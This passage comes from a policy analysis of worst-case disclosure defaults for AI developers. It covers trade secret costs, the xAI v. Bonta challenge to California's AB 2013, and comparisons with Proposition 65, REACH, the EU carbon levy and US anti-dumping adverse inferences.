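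All firms in Verrecchia's model lose the same amount by disclosing, so the cut-off works as it did for an auditor's fee, and silence is still a bad sign. But a secret can be worth billions to one company and nothing to another, even if both would pay roughly the same for an audit.

### When the safest developers have the most to hide

In two papers from 1990, the loss a firm suffers from disclosing news depends on what the news is. One of them, Alfred Wagenhofer's *Voluntary Disclosure with a Strategic Opponent*, models a firm whose good news raises its share price but may also provoke a competitor into moving against it. Full disclosure can still be stable in this model, but so can outcomes in which the firm withholds some of its good news.

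*Financial Disclosure Policy in an Entry Game*, by Masako Darrough and Neal Stoughton, describes an established firm that wants investors to think its market is profitable but wants a potential competitor to think it isn't. The firm may publish bad news and withhold good news to keep the competitor out. Darrough and Stoughton concluded that a stronger threat of entry can increase disclosure, because silence doesn't protect a firm whose competitor would enter anyway.

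For AI, suppose the safest models are safe because of original training methods that rivals would like to copy. A developer with a score of 0 loses 120 by disclosing its methods, and the loss falls by 1.5 for each point of risk until it reaches zero at a score of 80. Up to that score, the cost of disclosing is 120 − 1.5r. Under a default of 100, a developer discloses if

r + (120 − 1.5r) ≤ 100, so r ≥ 40.

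| Risk score | Loss from disclosing | Total if it discloses | Total if it stays silent | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 120 | 120 | 100 | Silence |
| 20 | 90 | 110 | 100 | Silence |
| 40 | 60 | 100 | 100 | Either |
| 60 | 30 | 90 | 100 | Disclosure |
| 80 | 0 | 80 | 100 | Disclosure |
| 95 | 0 | 95 | 100 | Disclosure |

Every developer who scores below 40 stays silent, and nearly all the others disclose. The silent developers are now the safest ones, with an average score of 20, but the law treats each of them as a 100. The regulator therefore conducts its most intrusive audits on the models that least need them.

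The default still gets the more dangerous 60% of developers to disclose, which is what a safety regulator wants most. Without it, all developers would stay silent and bear a burden of 50, because disclosing would bring each one's total to at least 80. But the regulator can't correct the unfairness by lowering the burden on silence to 20, the true average of the silent group, because everyone would then stop disclosing.

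The opposite pattern, in which the loss from disclosing rises with risk, is at least as plausible, because the most capable models may be both the most dangerous and the most worth copying. If the loss equals half the score, developers with scores up to about 67 disclose, and the silent ones are the most dangerous. Compute and architecture probably fit this pattern better, while techniques for making models safer fit the first. A drafter can't tell from silence alone which pattern holds, and so needs other evidence before treating silence as a sign of danger.

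### What developers stand to lose

xAI, the developer of Grok, has given an unusually detailed account of what it fears from rivals, in a court challenge to AB 2013, California's law requiring summaries of training data. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) uses legal data as an example. Many developers would collect material from court websites, but one that also thought of less obvious sources, such as the legal website Justia, might train a better model. A rival that learned of the source could immediately collect the same material.

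xAI claims trade secrets in the sources of its data, the size of its datasets and its methods of cleaning them. The claim about cleaning is the most convincing, because a good method can be expensive to find and cheap to copy. The claim about size is weaker. Meta published the number of tokens it used to train Llama 3, and Thinking Machines Lab did the same for Inkling, although both companies also released the models themselves and so had less left to protect.

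Employees can also take secrets with them when they leave, and a company can't count on a court for a remedy. In June 2026, a judge dismissed xAI's trade secret suit against OpenAI, finding that xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI staff (Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*). xAI has appealed (MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026)).

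Developers also cite security. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) recounts how computer security researchers have argued about this kind of secrecy for more than a century. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system should remain safe even if the enemy captured it. Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a design can slow attackers, who must first work out how the system operates. But it is a poor main defence, because any flaw is there whether or not anyone has published it, and secrecy keeps away outsiders who might have found it before attackers did.

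By that standard, the security argument is good for only a few details of an AI model. An exact list of the terms a developer uses to filter out weapons research could help someone work out what the filter missed. Disclosing the total training compute seems unlikely to help an attacker.

Disclosure can also invite lawsuits. After Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors, no company's lawyers will think a list of training books harmless. Even in court, developers have reason to disclose as little as possible. In one copyright case, Meta identified only nine magazine issues, from a 17-year period, as training material. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that the judge told Meta's lawyer this "seems rather fanciful to me".

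### Which losses should count

Suppose that publishing its data sources would cost a developer $100 million. It would lose $30 million in sales to rivals that copied it, spend $10 million on extra security, and pay $60 million in damages to authors whose books it had copied unlawfully.

Society should count the full $10 million as a loss, but not the $60 million, because that money goes to people the developer legally owes. If disclosure also attracted baseless lawsuits, the cost of defending against them would be a loss too, and innocent developers would also bear it.

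The $30 million in lost sales is harder to judge, because much of it moves from one company to another and customers may get better or cheaper models as a result. The harm comes later, when developers that expect rivals to copy their methods spend less on finding new ones. A drafter should count that lost research, which could be worth more or less than the lost sales.

A drafter needs both totals, because the losses that society should count determine whether disclosure is worth requiring, but the developer weighs the full $100 million when deciding whether to disclose. If a drafter set the cost of silence at $50 million because the losses that society should count came to only $40 million, the developer would still stay silent.

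Outsiders can't easily separate the parts, because a company may call all of them trade secrets. Legal scholars have proposed a way to test such claims in the related field of automated decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job interview. They treat the companies that build and use these systems as agents of the public, whose private interests can differ from the public's. Companies usually defend secrecy by saying that applicants would game the rules and that rivals would copy them. Either claim may be true, but a company may also use it to hide a bad system.

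Their test is based on the system's mistakes. Suppose a lender wrongly rejects 5% of creditworthy men and 20% of creditworthy women. This gap suggests that the lender has put its own convenience first, so the presumption should be that it must disclose more unless it can justify keeping the details secret. The case for secrecy is stronger when mistakes are few and evenly spread. The scholars argue that companies can ordinarily disclose the characteristics of their training data and their main design choices without harming innovation, especially if disclosure can be partial, staged or limited to certain audiences.

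Bad results, rather than silence, would trigger this presumption, so it would spare the safe developers that a worst-case default penalised in the example. It also requires outsiders to see the results, which is feasible for loans but harder for a general-purpose chatbot, because there is no agreed way to measure error across its millions of answers. One comparable sign would be a language model scoring much higher on a published test than on new questions of the same difficulty, which could trigger a presumption that the developer had trained the model on the test.

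### Showing the secret to fewer people

A less drastic solution than waiving the default is to reduce what developers lose by disclosing. If only a regulator, a court or an auditor sees the file, rivals learn little from it. The table below uses the earlier example, in which the safest developers have the most valuable secrets, with the default still at 100.

| Share of the loss that remains | Who discloses | Total for a score of 0 | Total for a score of 40 | Total for a score of 80 |
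| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of it (publication) | Scores from 40 | 100, by staying silent | 100 | 80 |
| Five-sixths | Everyone | 100 | 90 | 80 |
| Half | Everyone | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| One-tenth | Everyone | 12 | 46 | 80 |

Reducing the loss by a sixth is enough to make everyone disclose, but the safest developers would still bear more than those with scores of 80. They would bear less only if the loss fell by more than a third. Raising the default to 120 would also make everyone disclose, but the safest developer would then bear 120 and the most dangerous one 100.

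American courts already limit who can see training data disclosed in lawsuits. PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* describes orders in cases involving OpenAI and Perplexity that restricted such data to "Attorneys' Eyes Only". xAI cites these orders as evidence that the data is valuable, but they also show that a developer can hand over its data without giving up the secret.

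California's SB 53 allows blacked-out passages, a milder form of confidentiality. In the LawAI commentary *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) calls such provisions a "safety valve". They lower the risk that a court will find a law unconstitutional, but they also reduce transparency somewhat.

Confidential disclosure to a regulator does little for researchers, customers, or authors who don't know that a developer used their books. A regulator that held the training methods of every leading developer would also be an attractive target for spies, so there would always be some risk of developers losing their secrets.

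Different forms of confidentiality also prevent different losses. If a developer shows its data to an author's lawyers under a protective order, its rivals learn nothing, but the author can still win damages. The order therefore prevents mainly the losses that society should count, and the developer remains liable for what it did. A confidential filing with a regulator that may not share it with claimants prevents both kinds of loss. A drafter who wants to protect secrets without shielding infringement would let the regulator tell an author whether a work was in the data, but keep the rest of the file closed.

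Another compromise is to delay publication. Security researchers often report a flaw privately to the company concerned and publish it after the company has had time to fix it, which Hall and colleagues describe as *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*. Developers could similarly file their training methods now and publish them in two years, when rivals would gain less from them. Historians and researchers would eventually get the file, but it would come too late for customers choosing between this year's models.

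### xAI v. Bonta

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. The case is the first major test of how far American law lets a state go in demanding information about training.

**The trade secret claim.** The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets can be such property. xAI argues that publishing a secret destroys it completely, so California takes the whole property when it orders disclosure. If that argument fails, xAI relies on a looser test that weighs a company's reasonable expectations, its economic loss and the character of the government's action. xAI points out that it began developing its models in 2023, before legislators had introduced AB 2013, and that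 the law gives companies no way to mark anything as confidential.

**The free speech claim.** The First Amendment protects the right not to speak as well as the right to speak. xAI asks for *strict scrutiny*, under which a state must show that a law serves a compelling interest and is closely tailored to it. It relies on *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied that test to a California law requiring social media companies to report how they moderate content. xAI also argues that consumers care about how a model performs, not about its data, so the summaries mostly help competitors.

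xAI also calls the law too vague to obey, because nobody can tell whether a "high-level summary" should be 100 words or 100 pages.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law on 4 March 2026. The judge accepted that datasets could hypothetically qualify as trade secrets, but found that xAI had described its own too abstractly (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026, *Trade Secrets 2026*), and complained of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*).

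The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of the reasoning on speech. Judge Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech, because they give potential customers information about a product, and applied *intermediate scrutiny*. This test requires the law to advance a substantial interest directly and to go no further than necessary. Bernal thought it "strains credulity" that no consumer could use information about training data. A patient, for instance, might want to know whether a developer had trained a model on medical literature.

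xAI lost at this stage because it had to show that it was likely to win in the end. But Bernal found a "distinct possibility" that it would still win on free speech, since evidence might show that high-level summaries are of little use to consumers or that the law demands too much.

The trade secret claim has another weakness. As a precaution, xAI posted a summary that it says reveals no secrets, and OpenAI and Anthropic posted theirs without suing. Sokhansanj argues that if the attorney general accepts such summaries as sufficient, xAI will struggle to show that the law takes anything from it. The summaries are nearly useless to authors because they are vague, but that vagueness helps protect the law in court. xAI would have a much better case against a law that required developers to disclose detailed internals.

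xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. California argued that the law calls only for factual, high-level descriptions and that xAI had not named one specific secret it would have to publish. xAI replied that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, Popular AI reports. The court had not ruled by 28 November. In the meantime the law remains in force, and Bernal has paused the rest of the case.

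Outside groups have tried to influence the appeal court's reasoning as well as the outcome. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed in support of California, compares the summary to an ingredient label and notes that developers don't have to hand over datasets, algorithms or source code. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) takes a similar position and favours a relaxed test for laws that give people accurate information about products. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains why the choice of test matters. If the court applied strict scrutiny and struck down AB 2013, nearly any disclosure law could be at risk, whereas a ruling on trade secrets or vagueness would probably threaten fewer.

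### The Oregon drug price case

A recent Ninth Circuit precedent favours California. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi*, decided in August 2025, the court upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies report on their prices and lets the state publish their trade secrets when that is in the public interest. The judges unanimously rejected the companies' general challenge under the Fifth Amendment. Judge Bea reasoned that Oregon had long recognised a public interest exception to trade secrecy, so the companies couldn't reasonably have expected absolute protection. Bea dissented on free speech, and would have applied strict scrutiny to the requirement that companies explain their pricing.

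xAI says that its case is different because Oregon decides case by case whether the public needs a secret, while AB 2013 orders publication across the board. This is a fair distinction if AB 2013 requires secrets at all.

The Supreme Court may still change the rules. The drug companies' association, PhRMA (2026), has asked it to review the Oregon case. SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day* (2026) lists the petition's two questions: whether correcting an imbalance of information about products is enough to justify a reporting requirement, and whether companies in highly regulated industries can have any reasonable expectation of keeping their secrets. In June 2026 the Court asked the federal government for its opinion (Scherer, 2026, *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions*).

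### Is expensive silence different from a command to speak?

AB 2013 requires developers to publish information, while a worst-case default lets them legally withhold it. A developer that stays silent keeps its secret, which helps answer the trade secret claim but doesn't remove the constitutional problem.

In *Monsanto*, the company had given the government safety data to register its pesticides. The Supreme Court found that disclosing data submitted while the law promised confidentiality could be a taking, but that disclosing data submitted after the law changed was not, because Monsanto then knew the terms and chose to register anyway. So a default that applied only to future models would be much safer than one that also covered models already released. AB 2013 covers models released as far back as January 2022, which Sokhansanj thinks could strengthen xAI's claim.

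Developers must have a real choice between disclosing and accepting the default, though. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit for which growers had to surrender part of their crop. PhRMA similarly objects that Oregon's law makes giving up property a condition of taking part in the market. A default that moved a developer that withheld information into a stricter class would resemble the pesticide rule, while one that banned its model from sale would look more like the raisin rule.

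In free speech cases, courts also consider a rule's effect, not just its form. *Speiser v. Randall* (1958) concerned a California tax exemption available only to veterans who declared that they did not advocate overthrowing the government. Nobody had to sign, but the Supreme Court treated the loss of the exemption as a penalty on speech and objected to making the veterans carry the burden of proof. Courts would probably be more tolerant of a default for AI, because it would concern facts about a product instead of political beliefs, but they would be unlikely to ignore the penalty just because silence remained legal.

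Presumptions must also be reasonable. In *Mobile, Jackson & Kansas City Railroad v. Turnipseed* (1910), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that presumed a railway was negligent when its train injured someone, and required "some rational connection" between the known fact and the presumed one. If the developers that stay silent are mostly the safest, as in the example at the start of this section, a presumption that silence means danger could fail that test.

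A state can defend the presumption more easily as a response to withheld evidence. In *Hammond Packing Co. v. Arkansas* (1909), a meat company refused to produce witnesses and documents, and the Supreme Court let the state's courts enter judgment against it, reasoning that the refusal amounted to admitting its defence was weak. The Court later limited such sanctions against parties that were unable to comply. This argument depends on the state having a valid right to the evidence, so it can't justify a worst-case default for information the state has no right to demand.

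A confidential filing improves the state's position on every count, because the secret keeps its value, the company doesn't have to address the public, and the regulator gets the fact it needs. Narrow questions also help. xAI objects to several of AB 2013's points only if they require more than a "yes" or "no". A default that required a developer to say whether it had kept test questions out of its training data, and let an auditor confirm the answer, would be much easier to defend than one that required the developer to disclose its full training recipe.

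### Trade secrets in Europe

European law gives legislators more room to require disclosure. Directive (EU) 2016/943 protects information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. But the directive does not override EU or national rules that require companies, in the public interest, to disclose information, including trade secrets, to the public or to authorities. A company can still object that a rule interferes disproportionately with its property or its freedom to do business, so the argument is usually about how much disclosure is necessary and who should see the information.

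The EU's Court of Justice took this approach in February 2025, in a case about credit scores. An Austrian woman couldn't get a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment had judged her a poor credit risk. When she asked how the assessment worked, the company behind it, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, cited trade secrets. The Court held that a company that claims trade secrets must give the allegedly secret information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

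The EU's AI Act balances disclosure against secrecy in advance by requiring training summaries that are broad in scope rather than technically detailed. The European Parliament wants to go further for copyright. In the March 2026 resolution that proposed a presumption about protected works, it took the view that a list of the works a developer used is not a trade secret.

This is doubtful as a general statement about trade secret law. A list can be secret, and xAI's example of the less obvious legal source shows how it could be valuable. Parliament's position is easier to defend if it means that authors' interest in the list should outweigh the developer's interest in hiding it. A list of titles also reveals much less than a full recipe, because it leaves out how often the developer used each work, what it filtered out and how it trained the model.

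## Have worst-case defaults produced information in other fields?

Worst-case defaults have produced a lot of information in other fields, mostly numbers that someone can check. Governments have applied them to chemicals, imported steel and foreign exporters, in some cases for decades. No such law has applied to AI for long enough to show whether developers would reveal valuable details.

Karkkainen (2006), in *Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation*, looked for contract law's penalty defaults in American environmental law. In this account, a *regulatory penalty default* is a harsh rule that a firm can escape by getting officials to approve an alternative. To get approval, the firm usually has to disclose what it knows, and sometimes has to produce new information.

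A worst-case default draws out information only if people believe it will be enforced. The Endangered Species Act bars landowners from damaging the habitat of protected animals, but since 1982 they have been able to get permits by submitting a conservation plan. For years hardly anyone applied, because plans were expensive, permits were uncertain, and officials rarely caught landowners who went ahead without one. That changed in the 1990s, when the Interior Department protected the California gnatcatcher, a small songbird, and so put building across much of southern California at risk. By September 2001, landowners around the country had negotiated more than 360 plans covering 30 million acres. To get a plan approved, they had to supply details of the land and its wildlife that officials could hardly have collected themselves.

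People can also escape a default by changing what they do, which may leave the public safer but no better informed. Federal agencies must write a full environmental report on any project with significant effects. Many add protective measures until the effects no longer count as significant, and then file a much shorter assessment. Agencies make about 50,000 findings of "no significant impact" a year, and Karkkainen thinks a large fraction of them depend on such measures. An AI developer could similarly escape a default by stopping a training run just below a compute threshold.

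A count of disclosures is therefore only part of the evidence, because the information also has to be accurate and usable. Some firms may instead accept the default, leave the market, or submit paperwork that contains no useful information.

### Proposition 65

Karkkainen's model case is California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986. The state keeps a list of chemicals that cause cancer or reproductive harm. A business that exposes people to a listed chemical has to warn them unless it can show the exposure poses no significant risk. For a carcinogen, that means no more than one extra case of cancer among 100,000 people exposed for life. A business that does neither risks a penalty of up to $2,500 a day for each violation. Anyone can sue, and private plaintiffs keep a quarter of the penalty.

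In one case, plaintiffs sued dentists for not telling patients that their fillings contained mercury. The plaintiffs offered no evidence that the mercury was harmful at those levels, but the court still put the burden on the dentists to prove that the risk was insignificant.

The state can spare businesses this trouble by publishing a *safe harbour level*, an exposure below which nobody has to warn. Polsky and Schwarzman (2020), in *The Hidden Success of a Conspicuous Law*, explain why companies wanted these levels. Under most federal chemical law, nothing happens to a company until the regulator sets a standard, so the company gains by withholding data and delaying the standard. Under Proposition 65, the duty to warn starts a year after the state lists a chemical, even if the state hasn't set a safe harbour level. Without that level, the company has to argue about the risk in court, with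 experts on both sides.

Companies therefore gave the state toxicity data and helped it set levels. The state published levels for 282 chemicals in the law's first six years. Karkkainen quotes a review panel that called this "100 years of progress" by federal standards. The pace then slowed, and by March 2019 the total had reached only 327, well under half of the listed chemicals. Researchers still fill some gaps. *Establishing Proposition 65 Safe Harbor Levels for Estragole and Methyleugenol in Cosmetics* (2026), for example, derives levels for two substances from what scientists know about a related one, safrole.

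Much of the other information that the law brought out never reached the public. Polsky and Schwarzman drew on interviews with 17 manufacturers, retailers, consultants and institutional buyers. A consultant described signing confidentiality agreements with a client's suppliers and discovering that a product had 42 ingredients, three of them on the state's list. The client had known of ten. A large household brand said it buys only from fragrance makers that reveal all their components to it, although the industry is known for guarding its formulas. Buyers demanded these disclosures, which Proposition 65 didn't require, because they could be sued over a chemical they didn't know about.

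The public mostly got warnings. A company that is unsure about an exposure can pay for a risk assessment and defend it in court, or it can put up a sign, which is much cheaper. For decades the standard wording didn't have to name the chemical. California changed that in 2018, but naming a chemical on a label still doesn't show how much of it is in the product. Like the "may include" answers in developers' training summaries, these warnings satisfy the law but leave the facts uncertain.

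Many companies, though, would rather change a product than put a warning on it. Researchers at the Silent Spring Institute and the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed 32 business leaders, and 78% said they had reformulated products to avoid a warning, according to Newser's *California Warning Labels Have Become a Joke. But They Work*. Food Packaging Forum's *California's Proposition 65 influences industry decision-making, research shows* (2025) adds that 69% used the law to get ingredient information from suppliers. Both shares are probably higher than in business generally, because these leaders were willing to talk to researchers about toxic chemicals.

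Proposition 65 also has the best evidence about its effects, because researchers could compare Californians with other Americans. *Trends in NHANES Biomonitored Exposures in California and the United States* (Knox, Schwarzman and colleagues, 2024) used blood and urine samples from a national health survey between 1999 and 2016. For 11 chemicals, there were samples from before and after California listed them. Levels of six fell significantly after listing, both in California and elsewhere. The change in California did not differ significantly from the change in the rest of the country for any of the 11.

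The law may still have worked despite that result. Manufacturers often reformulate a product for the whole country, so people in other states may have benefited too, which makes them a poor comparison group. But the result leaves little support for the law's more enthusiastic defenders. David Roe, who helped write the law, credited it with an 85% fall in California's airborne emissions of carcinogens from 1988 to 1997, compared with 50% nationally, but that comparison doesn't account for the state's other pollution rules.

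Knox and colleagues also found signs that companies had replaced listed chemicals with similar unlisted ones. Median levels of bisphenol A, used in plastics, fell by 15% nationally between 2013–14 and 2015–16, after California listed it. Levels of bisphenol S, a similar chemical that wasn't listed, rose by 20%. A default that named particular training methods could have the same result if developers switched to close variants that the law didn't mention.

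### REACH and the half-empty file

The EU's chemicals law, REACH, relies on a harsher threat, which its supporters sum up as "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports more than a tonne of a substance a year has to register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and supply safety information, or it can't legally sell the substance.

By the last big deadline, in May 2018, companies had registered nearly 22,000 substances under REACH in over 90,000 dossiers, according to *REACH Evaluation* (2018). In the years when REACH began, American law didn't require producers to generate any data on toxicity, according to *California Out in Front*. The contrast suggests that REACH made companies disclose far more than they otherwise would have. But the evidence is descriptive, because REACH took effect across the whole EU and there is no proper comparison group.

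Many of the files are incomplete, however. In 2016, ECHA asked for missing information after 168 of 183 checks (Citeline's *ECHA Report* (2017)). In 2025, it sent 208 requests after 214 checks, according to Product Safety Letter's *ECHA Faulted 208 for REACH Data in 2025* (2026). ECHA picks files that look incomplete, so the average file is presumably better. Still, it has been finding similar gaps for a decade, and it judged only 70% of the replies it assessed in 2025 sufficient.

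Under certain conditions, REACH allows companies to leave out a test and give a reason, or to use results for a similar substance instead. BMUV's *REACH Compliance*, a German government project, screened 1,932 dossiers on chemicals sold in very large volumes. Companies did one or the other so often that many dossiers needed further analysis to determine whether they complied.

REACH has this problem because a company avoids the default by registering, even if the registration is poor. In 2019, ECHA stated that it had no legal mandate to take a substance off the market because of a failed check (Chemycal (2019)). It can demand the missing data, but national authorities have to enforce the demand. In an earlier round of inspections, authorities mostly gave written or verbal advice and rarely used fines or criminal complaints, according to a presentation published by ECHA. A company therefore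 risks losing its market if it files nothing, but will probably only receive advice if its dossier is incomplete.

Even the threat against unregistered sales has limits. EU Chemicals Platform's *Enforcement Forum finds non-compliance in imported substances, mixtures and products* (2026) reports that a third of the substances checked in imported mixtures lacked a registration. The totals also don't show how many products companies withdrew because testing cost too much, since a withdrawn chemical, like one that was never sold, leaves no dossier.

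Regulators have also struggled to use the information they received. ECHA had checked 23.5% of dossiers by the end of 2025, according to CIRS Group's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations* (2026). The campaign group ClientEarth complained in *No data no market* (2023) that of about 26,000 registered substances, "maybe 500 are truly studied, tracked and understood". That figure is a campaigner's rough guess, but clearly far fewer substances are understood than registered. An AI regulator that received full technical files from every developer could have the same problem.

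### The carbon border levy

Since January 2026, the EU has charged importers of steel, cement and some other goods for the carbon dioxide emitted in making them. An importer can report a plant's actual emissions, once an accredited verifier has confirmed them, or use a default value. HSF Kramer's *Operationalisation and simplification of the EU CBAM* explains that importers may choose freely between the two for everything except electricity.

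The default is usually the average for the exporting country plus a mark-up. For steel, the mark-up is 10% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 30% from 2028. If there are no reliable data for a country, the EU uses an average of the ten highest values, which is closer to a worst case.

Suppose a country's steel plants emit an average of 2.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, and importers pay €80 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The default would then be 2.75 tonnes in 2026 and 3.25 in 2028.

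| Plant's true emissions per tonne of steel | Gain from reporting, 2026 | Gain from reporting, 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 tonnes | €60 | €100 |
| 2.5 tonnes | €20 | €60 |
| 3.5 tonnes | −€60 | −€20 |

The cleaner plants have a strong reason to report. The dirtiest plant does better by staying silent in both years, because it counts as cleaner than it is under the default. A middling default would likewise let the riskiest AI developers stay silent.

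The EU had reasons for not setting the mark-up higher. According to the text of the rules on Europalov, officials based it on how much individual European plants differ from the European average, because they couldn't be sure of the quality of data from plants abroad. They phased it in partly to avoid sudden price rises and partly because there might not be enough verifiers at first. A severe default would have penalized clean plants that couldn't find a verifier.

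Even this default is expensive. *EU Commission finalizes CBAM benchmarks, default values ahead of January 2026 launch* (Bolotova, 2025) reports a buyer's estimate of more than €200 a tonne for the levy on Indian steel, when a large shipment had just sold for about $510 a tonne. Another trader complained of the mark-ups' "punitive nature".

It is too early to know whether the levy will bring out better data. Verification of actual emissions starts only in 2027 (EUROMETAL's *Provisional CBAM calculation values pass committee vote*), because verifiers need a full year of figures for 2026. The Commission seems to expect many importers to use the defaults in the first few years. The only evidence so far is the reports from a trial period that began in late 2023, during which importers had to report emissions but paid nothing. They could use defaults without limit for the first three quarterly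 reports, after which the EU capped estimates at 20% of the emissions of complex goods (VATupdate's *Commission publishes default values for determining embedded emissions during CBAM transitional period* (2023)).

Those reports did show that a small share of importers accounted for the vast majority of the emissions, and the EU used this finding to exempt small importers from the levy.

Setting the defaults also took a lot of work, because a default based on averages requires the regulator to know a good deal already. The regulation that sets them is more than 2,400 pages long and gives a value for each product from each country. In 2026 the Commission had to add values it had missed, including some for metals from Zambia and Zimbabwe.

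### Adverse inferences in trade law

American trade law comes closest to presuming the worst. A foreign company is *dumping* if it sells goods in the United States for less than their normal price, usually what it charges in its home market. If a company sells a product for $120 at home and $100 in America, the margin is 20%, and the Commerce Department can impose a 20% duty to cancel it.

Commerce needs the exporter's own sales records to calculate the margin, but it has no subpoena power in these investigations. *Striking a Balance* (2018) explains that Commerce relies on *adverse inferences* instead. If an exporter doesn't cooperate to the best of its ability, Commerce can fill the gap with facts that are bad for the exporter. According to a text published by the U.S. Court of International Trade, the aim is that nobody should get a better result by refusing to cooperate than by cooperating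 fully.

The law lets Commerce use any margin from any stage of the same case, so it can pick the highest one it has found. Commerce gave the German paper maker Koehler a rate of 75.36%. It also tried to give another exporter, China Kingdom, a rate of 223.01%, but the U.S. Court of International Trade rejected that rate as contrary to law. On goods worth $10 million, an exporter with a true margin of 20% would face a duty of $2 million if it cooperated and $22.3 million at 223.01%, a rate at which few companies could go on selling.

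Exporters that want to keep their American customers therefore have a strong reason to share their records, but some still don't. Judge Pogue recounts that the Vietnamese shrimp exporter Grobest tried to have a re-examination of its rate cancelled, but Commerce refused and assigned it an adverse rate. Nobody can tell from court cases how often exporters cooperate, because those who cooperate and accept the result have no reason to sue. There is no comparison group here either. The main reason to think adverse inferences work is that Commerce has been able to calculate margins from foreign companies' private records without any power to seize them.

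Exporters don't always report honestly. Koehler received its high rate because it fraudulently left some home-market sales out of its data, and Commerce received the evidence only after issuing its final results. In China Kingdom's case, Commerce also penalised a company because its affiliate refused to let officials verify its figures. A severe default gives exporters a reason to file something, but Commerce still has to check what they file.

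When a company's answers are incomplete in a trade case, Commerce often applies a *partial* adverse inference, which covers only the missing part. For the steel pipe maker Ta Chen, it used the highest available margin for certain sales and the company's own figures for the rest. In *Gerber Food (Yunnan) Co. v. United States* (2005), the Court of International Trade ruled that Commerce had gone too far by throwing out all the data that two exporters had submitted. The European Parliament's proposal on copyright has no partial option.

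An exporter that can't produce what Commerce requests is expected to say what it can produce. The German steel maker Salzgitter received a rate of 22.9% after failing to supply some information. The appeals court agreed that the request had imposed an unreasonable burden, but upheld the inference because Salzgitter hadn't proposed a reasonable alternative (FindLaw). A similar rule could help with AI developers that never recorded where their data came from. Pleading ignorance wouldn't be enough, but they could offer to search the files they still have.

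### How AI compares

These fields differ from AI, and from one another, in how easily a regulator can measure the undisclosed fact, identify its worst value and check what is disclosed, and in how much the secret is worth.

| | Agreed measure | Known worst case | Cheap test | Value of the secret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carbon levy | Tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of product | Can be estimated, though the usual default is an average | Fairly, but verifiers are scarce | Low |
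| Trade law | Dumping margin | The highest margin found so far | Audit of sales records | Moderate, and officials hold the records |
| Proposition 65 | Exposure compared with a risk level | A significant risk | Cheap to detect a chemical, expensive to assess its risk | High for some formulas |
| REACH | A set list of tests | None, so the penalty is no sale | No, safety tests are expensive | Moderate |
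| Training compute | Number of operations | The strictest class | Yes, from chip records | Moderate |
| Training data | None for a whole dataset, yes or no for a single work | Use of the work | Cheap to confirm use, hard to rule it out | High |
| Architecture | None | None | Partly, by inspecting the code | High |

**Training compute** is most like the emissions covered by the carbon levy. A steel plant calculates its emissions from the fuel it burns, much as EngGPT2's developers calculated their compute from chip-hours and chip speed. In both cases an outsider can check the calculation, and the result reveals little about how the producer works. A compute default would also be far easier to write, since one threshold could replace the levy's 2,400 pages of averages. A drafter can avoid the levy's weakness by presuming that an undisclosed model falls in the strictest class, rather than that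 it is typical. Enough auditors would have to be available before the default took effect.

Proposition 65 is the closest match for training data. Both involve a long list of specific items, and a business has to show that it didn't expose anyone to a given chemical or, in the case of AI, didn't train on a given book. If the comparison holds, a worst-case default would lead developers to publish vague warnings wherever the law accepted them and to drop some disputed sources, and start-ups to question the companies whose models they build on. The most useful result might be an agreed standard for searching a dataset. Chemical companies helped California set safe levels because they feared having to argue about each one in court, and AI developers could have the same reason to help define an adequate search.

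The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a laboratory can find lead in a cup without the manufacturer's help, but nobody can reliably tell whether a finished model was trained on an obscure novel. Enforcement would therefore have to work more like trade law, with officials checking a company's private records and penalising only gaps in them.

**Architecture** has no good match in other fields. REACH is the nearest, because it also requires a technical file without presuming any particular bad answer, and a product without a file can be kept off the market. But chemists agree on which tests belong in a REACH dossier, and companies still leave many of them out. AI researchers have no comparable list of the design details that matter for safety. A developer could send the regulator a hundred accurate pages on its architecture and leave out the one idea its rivals would pay for, and the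 regulator probably wouldn't notice.

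## How severe can a default be before it does more harm than good?

A company can usually avoid the sales ban in the EU's chemicals law by running the required tests, but an AI developer may have no way to prove that what it discloses about its model is true. A developer in that position will leave the market if the default costs it more than the market is worth.

### When developers leave

Let V be what a developer earns in a market, in the same units as the burden. The developer can disclose and bear r + c, or stay silent and bear D. It leaves the market if r + c and D both exceed V.

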